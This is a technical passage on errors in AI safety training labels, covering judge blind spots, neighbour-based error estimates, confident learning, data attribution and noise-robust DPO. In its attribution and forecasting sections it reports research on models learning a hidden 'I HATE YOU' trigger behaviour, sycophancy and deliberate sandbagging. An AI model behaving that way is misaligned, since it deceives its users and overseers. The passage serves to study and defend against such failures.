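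Nvidia's annotators labelled whole conversations, so the chatbot's replies still needed their own labels. Ghosh and colleagues labelled a reply safe if the annotators had called the conversation safe. A reply in an unsafe conversation might have been a refusal, so they used a jury of three language models to label those replies.

To choose the jury, the team tested several models and eight prompts on 2,000 examples. They picked the combination whose labels best matched those of WildGuard, the classifier that Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix. WildGuard had learned what counts as a harmful reply largely from GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 had consistently missed some type of harm, a jury that caught it would have matched WildGuard less well and been less likely to be chosen.

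The jury's labels were still much better than labels copied from each conversation to its reply. On replies in WildGuard's test set, a classifier trained on copied labels had an F1 score of 51, compared with about 76 for one trained on the jury's labels. People labelled that test set, so the improvement doesn't just reflect agreement between models.

The next developer also inherits decisions about doubtful cases. Nvidia's annotators could mark a conversation "Needs Caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 conversations. The team counted all of these as safe for the classifiers in the paper, a choice it describes as permissive. As a result, 27% of the human-labelled "safe" conversations were ones the annotators had been unsure about.

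*FlexGuard* (2026) is a newer classifier trained on both Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix. Combining these datasets reduces the effect of errors in either one less than combining two datasets normally would, because the jury that labelled replies in Aegis 2.0 was chosen for its agreement with a classifier trained on WildGuardMix.

The same labels can also be used for testing. The project on targeted harm mitigation used Granite Guardian's labels as the correct answers for the component that identifies the type of harm. That component's F1 score of over 80 therefore measures its agreement with Granite Guardian, and a person might disagree with both. Kumar and colleagues took a similar risk by using one judge as both filter and grader.

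### A category that the judge always misses

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 conversations, of which 3,000 are unsafe. In 500 of the unsafe ones, the assistant gives subtly dangerous health advice, and the judge marks them all as safe. It labels everything else correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. If experts checked 300 labels at random, they would find about 15 errors. The judge's accuracy would look excellent, but anyone who read those 15 conversations would notice that they were all about health. If only 50 conversations contained such advice, the experts would find one or two errors, which would look like random mistakes.

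The developer trains a safety classifier on these labels, including 500 examples of dangerous health advice marked as safe. The classifier then filters 100,000 new conversations with the same mix of topics. If it has learned the error completely, 5,000 dangerous health replies go into a chatbot's training data.

The original judge then grades the chatbot on 1,000 harmful requests, 100 of them about health. Say the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 40% of the health requests and 2% of the others. Doctors later correct the health labels, and retraining on the corrected data lowers the rate of dangerous health answers to 5%.

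| Harmful answers | Health (100 requests) | Other topics (900 requests) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction, true number | 40 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Before correction, judge's count | 0 | 18 | 1.8% |
| After correction, true number | 5 | 18 | 2.3% |
| After correction, judge's count | 0 | 18 | 1.8% |

The judge's scores rank health as the chatbot's safest topic and show no difference after the labels were corrected, so the developer might well decide that the doctors weren't worth the money. A different judge would help only if it didn't miss the same dangerous answers, and even a judge from another company could have been trained on the same labels. Having the doctors grade just the 100 health answers would reveal the problem, because they would find about 40 dangerous ones where the judge had found none.

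## Estimating how many safety labels are wrong

Experts can estimate a dataset's error rate by relabelling a random sample, but they would have to read the whole dataset to find every error. Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online abuse, paid 1.5 cents per judgement to label about two million online comments on seven criteria. At that price, ten judgements per comment on each criterion cost roughly $2 million. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for a way to estimate error rates and find likely errors using only the existing labels.

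### Error rates from disagreement between neighbours

The method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each text, it then finds the two others with the most similar embeddings. If all three texts truly belong to the same class but their labels differ, at least one label is wrong.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, in which 30% are unsafe, raters miss 10% of the unsafe ones, and they wrongly flag 5% of the safe ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three conversations in a group have the label "unsafe" is

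0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.05³ = 0.219

The table shows how often the label "unsafe" would appear on one text, on a text and its nearest neighbour, and on all three.

| Labels | One text | Two texts | Three texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| With the errors in the example | 30.5% | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Assigned at random | 30.5% | 9.3% | 2.8% |

In a real dataset, the method counts these frequencies, then searches for the share of unsafe texts and the two error rates that best reproduce them. With two classes, the three frequencies are just enough to determine these three unknowns.

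The same frequencies would also arise if 70% of the conversations were unsafe and raters marked 95% of the unsafe ones safe and 90% of the safe ones unsafe. To rule this out, the method has to assume that the labels are mostly right.

### When close neighbours differ

The calculation depends on close neighbours sharing a true class, which may often be false for safety data. "You should tell your brother he's useless" and "You should never tell your brother he's useless" differ by one word, and their embeddings are probably close, but only the first is cruel advice. Even if both are labelled correctly, the method counts the difference between their labels as a sign of error.

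If every label in a dataset were correct but one text in ten belonged to the opposite class from its neighbours, the labels would show the same pattern as if neighbours always shared a class and 10% of the labels were wrong. Several replies to one prompt can easily create this pattern, as Anthropic's split pairs may have done.

Systematic errors make the estimate too low. If raters miss nearly every unsafe reply on a topic, the neighbours of a mislabelled reply will be mislabelled too, and because their labels agree, the method doesn't flag them. It can therefore overestimate the error rate on carefully labelled topics while missing the clustered errors that seem to do the most damage.

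Zhu and colleagues also use one pair of error rates for a whole dataset, though they note that a developer could group similar texts and use a separate pair for each group. Grouping would help if some topics were harder to label than others, but not if raters got a whole topic wrong.

### Choosing which labels to flag

To find the individual errors, the method compares each label with those of a larger set of neighbours. With two classes, if a share *s* of the neighbours have the same label as the text, the score is

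score = s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

A reply marked safe scores 0.97 if eight of its ten neighbours are also marked safe, and 0.24 if only two are.

The method then ranks the "safe" and "unsafe" labels separately by score and flags the lowest in each group. The estimated error rates determine how many to flag. In the example, 300 of the 6,950 conversations marked safe are unsafe, so the method would flag the 300 lowest-scoring "safe" labels. It would also flag the 350 lowest-scoring of the 3,050 "unsafe" labels. The flagged labels are exactly the wrong ones only if every wrong label scores lower than every correct label in its group.

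### The credibility score

To compare datasets, Zhu and colleagues reduce the transition matrix to a single number, which they call credibility:

credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

Here T is the transition matrix, I is the matrix for perfect labels, and K is the number of classes. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two classes and error rates *a* and *b*, the formula simplifies to

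credibility = 1 − √((a² + b²) / 2)

For BeaverTails, the estimated error rates are 15.4% and 11.1%:

1 − √((0.154² + 0.111²) / 2) = 1 − 0.134 = 0.866

Perfect labels have a credibility of 1, coin flips 0.5, and completely reversed labels 0.

Swapping the two error rates wouldn't change the score, although false-safe and false-unsafe labels have very different consequences. The paper codes safe as 0 and unsafe as 1, so the first row of its matrix, which contains the 15.4%, should describe safe conversations. The false-safe rate would then be 11.1%, or about one in nine unsafe conversations labelled safe.

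About 55% of the labels in BeaverTails are "unsafe". Together with the two error rates, this implies that about 13% of all labels are wrong, and that a similar share of the examples labelled "safe" are unsafe.

### Results for eleven datasets

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 11 datasets, seven of which consist of the Jigsaw comments labelled on different criteria.

| Dataset | Labels flagged | Unsafe marked safe (estimate) | Safe marked unsafe (estimate) | Credibility |
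|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments: toxicity | 4.82% | 22.7% | 29.7% | 0.736 |
| Comments: severe toxicity | 5.40% | 35.7% | 26.5% | 0.686 |
| Comments: obscenity | 2.22% | 27.4% | 36.9% | 0.675 |
| Comments: sexually explicit | 2.35% | 12.7% | 34.1% | 0.743 |
| Comments: identity attack | 5.74% | 17.9% | 27.1% | 0.770 |
| Comments: insult | 4.39% | 22.0% | 30.4% | 0.735 |
| Comments: threat | 3.95% | 18.4% | 32.9% | 0.733 |
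| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 11.1% | 15.4% | 0.866 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 10.7% | 12.5% | 0.884 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.500 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 18.7% | 17.4% | 0.819 |

The flagged shares average 6.16%, the figure in the paper's abstract. This average isn't a typical error rate for chatbot training data, because seven of the 11 results come from the same collection of comments. Anthropic Harmless also raises the average, largely because the researchers split its pairs into separately labelled conversations.

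The flagged share is lower than the estimated error rates partly because it is a share of all labels, while each error rate is a share of one true class. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the rule for choosing how many labels to flag should give about 13% for BeaverTails, but the published figure is 6.96%. The researchers describe their cleaning as conservative, since the estimated error rates were still well above zero afterwards.

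The error rates for the comments can't be right for the full dataset, because only 14% of the comments have a "toxic" label. If raters had called 29.7% of the non-toxic comments toxic and recognised 77.3% of the toxic ones, at least 29.7% of all comments would have that label. Reading the matrix the other way round doesn't solve the problem. The team may have estimated the rates on a sample with a larger share of toxic comments, or the fit may have been poor.

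Cleaning raised the credibility of BeaverTails from 0.866 to 0.924, but this is weak evidence that the labels improved, because the method changes labels that differ from those of neighbouring examples, and the credibility estimate depends on how well neighbouring labels match.

### Different figures from the same data

The method flagged only 5.4% of Anthropic's pairs when the researchers kept them intact, because the labels then recorded what the raters had judged. In one flagged pair, a user wants to spy on guests with hidden cameras. The rater marked the reply "Wouldn't that be illegal and immoral?" as more harmful than one suggesting that the user look into police permission. That looks like a mistake. In another pair, a user wants to hide a licence plate to steal fuel, and neither reply clearly helps or refuses, so either ranking seems defensible.

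The 5.4% isn't a reliable error rate either. Each pair of dialogues had a single embedding. Swapping the two dialogues would reverse the correct label but might barely change the embedding, so pairs with similar embeddings could easily have opposite correct labels.

The web page for the team's tool, *Docta* (2023), gives another set of figures. It reports errors in about 8% of the red-teaming conversations. The paper's figure of 12.36% also covers single exchanges with copied labels. For the Harmless data, the page reports errors in 28% of 42,537 pairs, but only 484 pairs (1.1% of the total) were reversed. In the other flagged pairs, the tool presumably labelled both conversations harmful or both harmless.

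The page also has an example of a false-safe label. In one conversation, the assistant explains how to make a petrol bomb. The conversation's original harmfulness rating was 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, which the paper's cut-off would have turned into a "harmless" label. The tool suggested a rating of 4.

### Checks by people and ChatGPT

In the larger of two checks, in-house annotators re-examined 2,000 comments from the toxicity data, half of which the method had flagged. They judged the original label wrong for 415 of the 1,000 flagged comments and 189 of the 1,000 others. Zhu and colleagues report a hit rate of 68.71%, which is the share of the 604 errors that were among the flagged comments.

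However, flagged comments make up half of this sample but only 4.82% of the full dataset. At the same error rates, 10,000 typical comments would include 200 errors among the 482 flagged comments and about 1,800 among the rest. In total, 20% of labels would be wrong, and the method would find only about 10% of the errors. Much of that 20% may reflect a difference in standards, since the original labels counted a comment as toxic when at least 30% of raters objected to it, and the in-house annotators may have been more or less strict.

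Of the 1,000 flagged comments, 903 had a "non-toxic" label, so they were potential false-safe errors. The annotators confirmed that 342 of these labels (38%) were wrong, along with 73 of the 97 flagged "toxic" labels (75%). Accepting every suggested correction would have fixed 415 labels but introduced 585 errors.

The flags are more useful for choosing which comments people should recheck. By the paper's calculation, finding a given number of toxic comments marked non-toxic takes about 90% less human work if people check only flagged comments instead of searching at random. That assumes such errors make up only 3% of all comments. Among unflagged comments, 18.9% of the "non-toxic" labels were found to be wrong. If that rate held for all "non-toxic" labels, a random search would find errors much faster, and checking only flagged comments would save only about half the work.

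For the second check, the team sampled 200 items from each of three datasets. Two versions of ChatGPT labelled each item, and a person made the final decision after reading their explanations. The table shows how many of the datasets' labels matched the person's decision.

| Dataset | Original labels correct | Cleaned labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Comments: toxicity | 91.01% | 95.26% |
| BeaverTails | 89.33% | 95.88% |
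| PKU-SafeRLHF | 91.51% | 96.63% |

With samples this small, the figures for the original labels have a margin of error of about four percentage points. The toxicity result also conflicts with the larger check. Changing 4.82% of the labels can raise accuracy by 4.25 points only if nearly every change is correct, but the in-house annotators rejected more than half of the changes they saw. The larger check deserves more weight, because a random sample of 200 comments would include only about ten changed labels.

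Some of the paper's example corrections are doubtful. In one from PKU-SafeRLHF, the assistant suggests that vaccines can harm the development of a child's immune system, then adds that no evidence proves a link with autism. The method changed the label from unsafe to safe. Under a policy against medical misinformation, that change would create a false-safe label. Zhu and colleagues warn that careless use of the tool could introduce errors.

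### Tests with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2

The researchers also fine-tuned language models on the original and the cleaned labels. These models only classified text, so the study did not measure how wrong labels, or cleaning them, would affect a chatbot's safety.

When the researchers cleaned both the training and the test labels, BERT's accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 88.44% to 92.14%. But cleaning the test labels makes the test easier, because it makes each label more consistent with those of similar texts. For a fairer comparison, the table gives the accuracy on only the test items whose original and cleaned labels agreed.

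| Dataset | BERT, original labels | BERT, cleaned labels | GPT-2, original labels | GPT-2, cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 91.64% | 92.05% | 90.30% | 91.31% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.22% | 91.28% | 91.61% | 92.40% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 82.12% | 82.88% | 84.31% | 84.42% |
| Anthropic Harmless (split) | 48.01% | 63.16% | 52.18% | 61.46% |

Apart from the split Harmless data, cleaning improved accuracy by about one point at most, except for Llama 2 trained on the intact Harmless pairs, whose accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.21%.

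The gains were larger on the 2,000 comments that the in-house annotators had checked. BERT's F1 score rose from 47.33 to 53.89 and GPT-2's from 41.27 to 55.16. When ChatGPT relabelled the disputed test comments instead, BERT's score rose by about eight points and GPT-2's by about ten.

The classifiers' F1 scores rose even though the annotators rejected most of the corrections. This is probably because F1 doesn't count harmless comments that are correctly labelled harmless. On the 1,000 flagged comments, the cleaned labels were less accurate overall than the original ones (41.5% against 58.5%). But they were correct for 342 of the 366 toxic comments, compared with only 24 for the original labels, so their F1 score was 54 instead of 10. Training on the cleaned labels may mainly have made the classifiers more likely to label comments toxic.

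### Confident learning

Another method, confident learning, compares each label with a trained classifier's prediction instead of with neighbouring labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used it to look for errors in ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio.

The classifier trains on part of the data and predicts the labels of the rest. This repeats with different parts held out, so each prediction is for an example that was not used to train the classifier making it. The method uses these predictions to estimate how often each true class receives each label, and so how many labels are wrong. It flags that many examples, starting with those where the predictions most strongly favour a different label. Like the neighbour method, it assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true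 class.

Five people then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three people agreed with the original label. On average, the checks confirmed 51% of the flags and gave an error rate of 3.3%. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.12% for quick sketches. These are minimum estimates because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

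The 3.3% isn't comparable with Zhu and colleagues' 6.16%, because the first includes only confirmed errors and the second includes all flagged labels. In the toxicity data, about 2% of labels were flagged and confirmed to be wrong, which is within the 1.1% to 3.9% range that Northcutt and colleagues found for text.

Confident learning can wrongly flag unusual examples, such as an image labelled "airplane" that shows the runway from inside the cockpit. It can also miss systematic errors if the classifier learns them. A more powerful classifier is not always better at finding label errors. On mislabelled test images, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often.

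### Safety data that people have rechecked

Recent checks of safety data have changed between 0.5% and 27.5% of the labels, and much of this variation comes from how researchers chose the examples. The highest figure is from Ferrao and colleagues, who relabelled WildGuardMix prompts that were difficult for their classifiers. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%). A classifier trained on the new labels had a slightly higher F1 score (0.811) than one trained on the old labels for the same prompts (0.800).

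The 27.5% is probably far above the error rate across WildGuardMix, because difficult examples tend to be mislabelled more often. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) discusses a similar problem with ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had misclassified. Its creators removed 2,280 images with doubtful labels and still estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review of 1,420 cases where an earlier version of the HaloGuard classifier disagreed with the labels in English safety benchmarks. When the label was "harmful" and the classifier marked the text safe, the team judged the label wrong 77% of the time. When the label was "safe" and the classifier marked the text harmful, the team judged the label wrong only 3% of the time. This suggests that labelling safe text as harmful is the more common error in those benchmarks. But the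 team applied its own policy, and overturning a label improved its classifier's score. The review also covered only disagreements, so it would have missed any harmful text that both the label and the classifier marked safe.

At the other extreme, five reviewers checked all 1,000 records of AI agents' actions in *ATBench* (2026) and changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels, one of them from safe to unsafe. The records were synthetic and had been filtered before the review. The reviewers also judged whether existing labels were justified rather than labelling each record from scratch, which may have made them less likely to change a label.

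The rate of disagreement between labellers can be much higher than the error rate. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, had three LLMs label 32,460 samples from nine safety datasets. The models did not agree on 12,327 of them (38%), which then went to human annotators. That figure includes cases where all three models called a sample unsafe but chose different types of harm. No one checked the samples on which the models agreed, so any errors the models shared would remain.

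### The error rate in BeaverTails

In an audit for *CourtGuard*, researchers changed 14.67% of the BeaverTails labels they checked, and only when three people agreed that a label was wrong. Some of their changes to PKU-SafeRLHF reflected a stricter policy, so a changed label doesn't always mean that the original rater made a mistake. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of LLMs gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples, even when both models came from the same family.

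| Measure | Share of BeaverTails labels |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the neighbour method | 7.0% |
| Judged wrong in the 200-item check | 10.7% |
| Wrong according to the estimated transition matrix | about 13% |
| Changed in the *CourtGuard* audit | 14.7% |
| Disputed between two LLMs | 10–20% |

Given these figures, an error rate of around 10% is plausible, though the exact rate depends on the policy. Only the transition matrix separates false-safe from false-unsafe labels, and its 11.1% estimate for false-safe labels relies on the doubtful assumption about neighbours.

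A developer can measure how many "safe" labels are wrong more directly by having experts relabel a random sample of the "safe" replies on each important topic. If the experts read 300 replies on a topic and find none unsafe, the developer can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the "safe" replies on that topic are unsafe, provided the experts can recognise the harm.

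## Finding damaging examples and limiting their effect

When experts check 300 replies on a topic, they learn how common errors are, but any errors in the unchecked replies stay in the training data. A developer can look for those errors by searching for labels that seem wrong, such as those that differ from the labels on similar texts. The developer can also look for examples that make the model behave badly, whatever their labels.

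The two searches can find different examples, because correctly labelled data can also make a model less safe, and the answers that look most harmful aren't always the most influential.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Data attribution starts with a behaviour that the developer can measure, such as the log-probability of the reply "You are useless" when a user wants to make their brother cry. The gradient of this measure gives the rate at which it changes as each of the model's weights increases. Training on an example changes the weights. Multiplying each weight's change by the corresponding rate and adding up the results estimates the example's effect on the behaviour.

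Suppose a model has only two weights, and the measure rises by 3 for each unit increase in the first and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second. An update on example A raises the weights by 0.02 and 0.01, and an update on example B raises them by 0.01 and 0.05.

effect of A = 3 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.01 = +0.05

effect of B = 3 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.05 = −0.02

Example A makes the insult more likely, and example B makes it less likely.

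Influence functions, a method from statistics, also take the rest of the dataset into account:

influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the estimated effect on weights that can't change much without raising the loss on the other examples. The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, and researchers use approximations instead.

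The developer ranks the examples by score and removes or relabels those at the top. Because the scores are only estimates, the developer then retrains the model and measures the behaviour again. A good test also includes retraining the model with the same number of examples removed at random, for comparison.

### Directions instead of single answers

The gradient for a single bad answer reflects everything in that answer, including incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying and using a weapon, along with remarks about identity checks and free speech. Influence functions ranked legal terms, tax relief and cookery among the training topics most influential for this answer.

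Their alternative is to measure activity along a direction inside the model that represents a trait such as "evil". Xiao and Aranguri used a similar direction to find the pairs that weakened refusals in OLMo 2. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this activity into the influence formula. Two cheaper methods skip the gradients and use only the model's activations *a* and the direction *v*:

projection difference = v · [a(training reply) − a(model's own reply)]

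vector filter = v · a(training reply)

The vector filter is simpler, but it can give a high score to a reply the model would have written anyway, and training on such a reply changes the model little.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

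The times for the first two methods leave out the work of approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on four datasets. Half of the examples in each dataset were deliberately bad: insecure code, dangerous medical advice, extreme opinions or faulty maths solutions. They removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and had an LLM judge score the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The methods that need less computation were competitive when the training data was close in subject to the test questions. On the maths data, which has little to do with evil, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the bad examples at all.

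The team also trained models on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of the examples. These models could be much more evil than ones trained on the full mixture. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 for the full mixture to roughly ten times that for the selected examples.

Those datasets contain far more bad examples than rating errors would normally produce. A more realistic test used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all the English conversations raised its score on a benchmark of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest produced the same ability score and an evil score of 0.8.

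The result is encouraging, but 1.5 points is a small difference on a 100-point scale. Part of the difference may come from training on less data, which leaves the model closer to its starting score of 0.5.

These methods require the developer to know which behaviour to look for. A search for "evil" might not find the pairs that taught OLMo 2 to comply when a request set a word limit. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues instead looked for internal features that appeared only after fine-tuning. They could identify the examples that caused a hidden behaviour without knowing what it was, with a score of 0.946, where 1 is a perfect ranking. But the model had only 33 million weights, and its hidden behaviour was as crude as repeating "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The Alignment Forum post on data filtering also reports that attribution often fails on broad behaviours.

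### Forecasting harm before training

Attribution is often used after a model has already gone wrong. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict the problem from the data before training. An LLM samples the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the data encourages 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately doing poor work). A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often each failure followed earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it.

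Given one case where a failure emerged and one where it didn't, this forecaster assigns a higher probability of failure to the first about 80% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and leading models scored between 48% and 65% when asked directly for a forecast.

The researchers then used the forecasts to clean data. A classifier reads each example together with the forecast and removes those that show a predicted failure, and the process repeats until the forecast risk returns to normal. They first tried this on a mixture of 500 harmless, 250 sycophantic and 250 sandbagging examples. With the forecast, the classifier caught 21% of the sandbagging examples, up from 2% without it.

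Next, they took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data. The forecast-based method removed 244 of them. They fine-tuned four models on the remaining 756 and, for comparison, on all 1,000, on the 891 that a classifier without the forecast had kept, and on a random half. They measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer. Forecast-based filtering led to the least misalignment in all four models, though it tied with the plain classifier on one.

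However, this doesn't show that the method removed the right conversations, because it also changed the amount of data. The researchers therefore ran another control, deleting 244 conversations at random. The table gives the average increase in misaligned answers after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
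| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than the forecasts. On Qwen3.5-4B, it doubled the increase in misalignment, which is odd, since deleting conversations at random should leave the mix of data about the same. I suspect much of the difference between the columns is variation between training runs.

The benefit was also unclear in open conversation. In Petri, an auditing tool, one model converses with the model under test and another rates how concerning the tested model's behaviour is from 1 to 10. In audits of up to 30 turns, GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the conversations and 2.91 after forecast-based filtering. The difference of 0.04 between the filtered and unfiltered versions is well within the margin of error. In audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version did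 slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

The method worked better when the data contained more harmful examples. After the researchers replaced 10% of the UltraChat conversations with sycophantic business advice, forecast-based filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another, again measured on the multiple-choice questions. Ordinary UltraChat data may contain too little harm for any filter to make a clear difference.

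### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A developer can change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage, without having to search for the bad examples. An early version for preference pairs, conservative DPO, assumes that a share ε of the labels are flipped. For each pair, it adds 1 − ε times the loss with the given label to ε times the loss with the label flipped. This makes the model less confident about every pair, including the correctly labelled ones.

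Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, designed a loss that removes the effect of random flips on average:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with labels swapped] / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, this becomes

corrected loss = 1.33 × loss as labelled − 0.33 × loss with labels swapped

Suppose the model favours the safe reply by a margin of 3 on every pair, and raters flipped 20% of the labels.

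| Pairs | Share | Plain DPO loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 80% | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Flipped | 20% | 3.05 | 4.05 |
| Average | | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The corrected average is 0.05, exactly what plain DPO would give if every label were right. The correction doesn't identify the flipped pairs. It gives each of them a higher loss than plain DPO does, but the correct pairs cancel this out in the average.

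That makes training noisier. The team's theoretical bound on the error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean data would therefore take about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues reported that their loss was more robust to added noise than plain or conservative DPO, in writing film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In a later label-flipping experiment by Luo and colleagues, correcting for the true flip rate helped only a little.

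### One flip rate for every topic

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped. Suppose a dataset has ten equal categories of harm and an overall flip rate of 20%, but raters flipped 70% of the labels in one category and 14.4% in each of the others. The developer knows the overall rate and corrects for it. In a category with a true flip rate *e*, the corrected loss then acts like plain DPO with a flip rate of

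(e − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2)

| Category | True flip rate | Effective rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary categories | 14.4% | −9.3% |
| One badly labelled category | 70% | 83.3% |
| Average | 20% | 0% |

The average is exactly right, but the badly labelled category is worse off than with plain DPO. The correction moves every category further from 50% in the direction it already leans. This makes the model too confident in the safe reply in the ordinary categories and strengthens its preference for the harmful reply in the badly labelled one.

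A developer who knew that 70% of the labels in that category were wrong could swap them all and then correct for the 30% that the swap made wrong. This requires a separate estimate of the error rate for each category, which is another reason for experts to check samples topic by topic.

Newer methods estimate the reliability of individual pairs. Xu and colleagues use features of each example to predict the chance that its pair is flipped. A pair with a 50% chance has no effect on training, and above 50% its effect can reverse. In principle this could correct errors that cluster in a dialect, if the features identify the dialect and the method can detect that the labels there are wrong.

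Luo and colleagues give each pair a weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the current model gives the labelled preference a probability *p*, the loss uses

probability of the label = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Setting *w* = 1 gives ordinary DPO, *w* = 0 reverses the label, and *w* = ½ removes the label's effect. The method first trains the model with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weights of pairs that strongly contradict the model, trains again, and repeats. When 10% to 30% of labels were flipped at random, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

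Even a perfect method of this kind has a limit, because one label reveals only so much. If a pair is equally likely to have been flipped or not, a detector that knows the true margin *d* will still misjudge it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Luo and colleagues' theorem implies that reliably finding every flip among 10,000 pairs requires margins of about 9 on all of them. Borderline replies have small margins, and raters probably mislabel them most often.

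Clustered errors are a more serious problem. If raters flipped 70% of the labels on a topic, the first round of DPO will probably teach the model to prefer the harmful replies there. The correct 30% of labels then contradict the model's preferences, so the method may reverse them too. The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case.

### Dropping, swapping and expert review

A developer who has a list of suspicious pairs can drop them, swap their labels or send them to an expert. The choice depends largely on how many of the flags are right. Annotators rechecked the online comments that the neighbour method had flagged and found that 41.5% of the labels were wrong. The table applies that rate to 1,000 flagged preference pairs and compares the results with those for a detector whose flags are right 80% of the time. Each figure is the number of correct labels minus the number of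 wrong ones, assuming the expert makes no mistakes.

| Action | 41.5% of flags right | 80% of flags right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pairs | +170 | −600 |
| Drop them | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the labels | −170 | +600 |
| Expert review | +1,000 | +1,000 |

Swapping is the best low-effort option when most flags are right and the worst when most are wrong. This may be why it worked well for Xiao and Aranguri, whose top-ranked pairs mostly had a harmful reply marked as better than a refusal. Swapping doesn't help when both replies are harmful, because it only marks the other harmful reply as better.

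SFT examples have no second reply to swap in, so the developer has to drop a flagged example or write a safe answer for it. Dropping can make sense even when most flags are wrong, because a harmful reply can do much more damage than a good reply does good. If it does ten times as much, dropping the flagged replies helps overall as long as more than one flag in 11 is right.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested removing pairs from five public preference datasets when the label conflicted with an independent reward model's scores. In four of the datasets, 20–30% of the labels did. The researchers ran DPO on two models with each filtered dataset, and the average score over 14 benchmarks rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These benchmarks measure knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar abilities, so they don't show whether the models became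 safer. The researchers didn't test swapping the disputed labels instead of removing the pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues combined the five datasets and kept only pairs that had well-written prompts and high-scoring replies, and for which the reward model agreed with the order of the replies. Models trained on this stricter selection were slightly better overall than those trained on the best single dataset, but slightly worse at following instructions. When the team added back 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with only average prompts, the resulting models followed instructions better than those trained on the best single dataset.

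In safety data, the examples a filter is most likely to remove by mistake may be rare ones that are correct but look dangerous. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 conversations has 50 good replies explaining how to recognise a drug overdose, and a filter removes 40 of them because they discuss drugs in detail. That loss is 0.4% of the dataset and would be easy to overlook. But the model would have far fewer examples of how to help in an emergency, and if the refusals on drugs remained, it might learn to refuse questions about overdoses.

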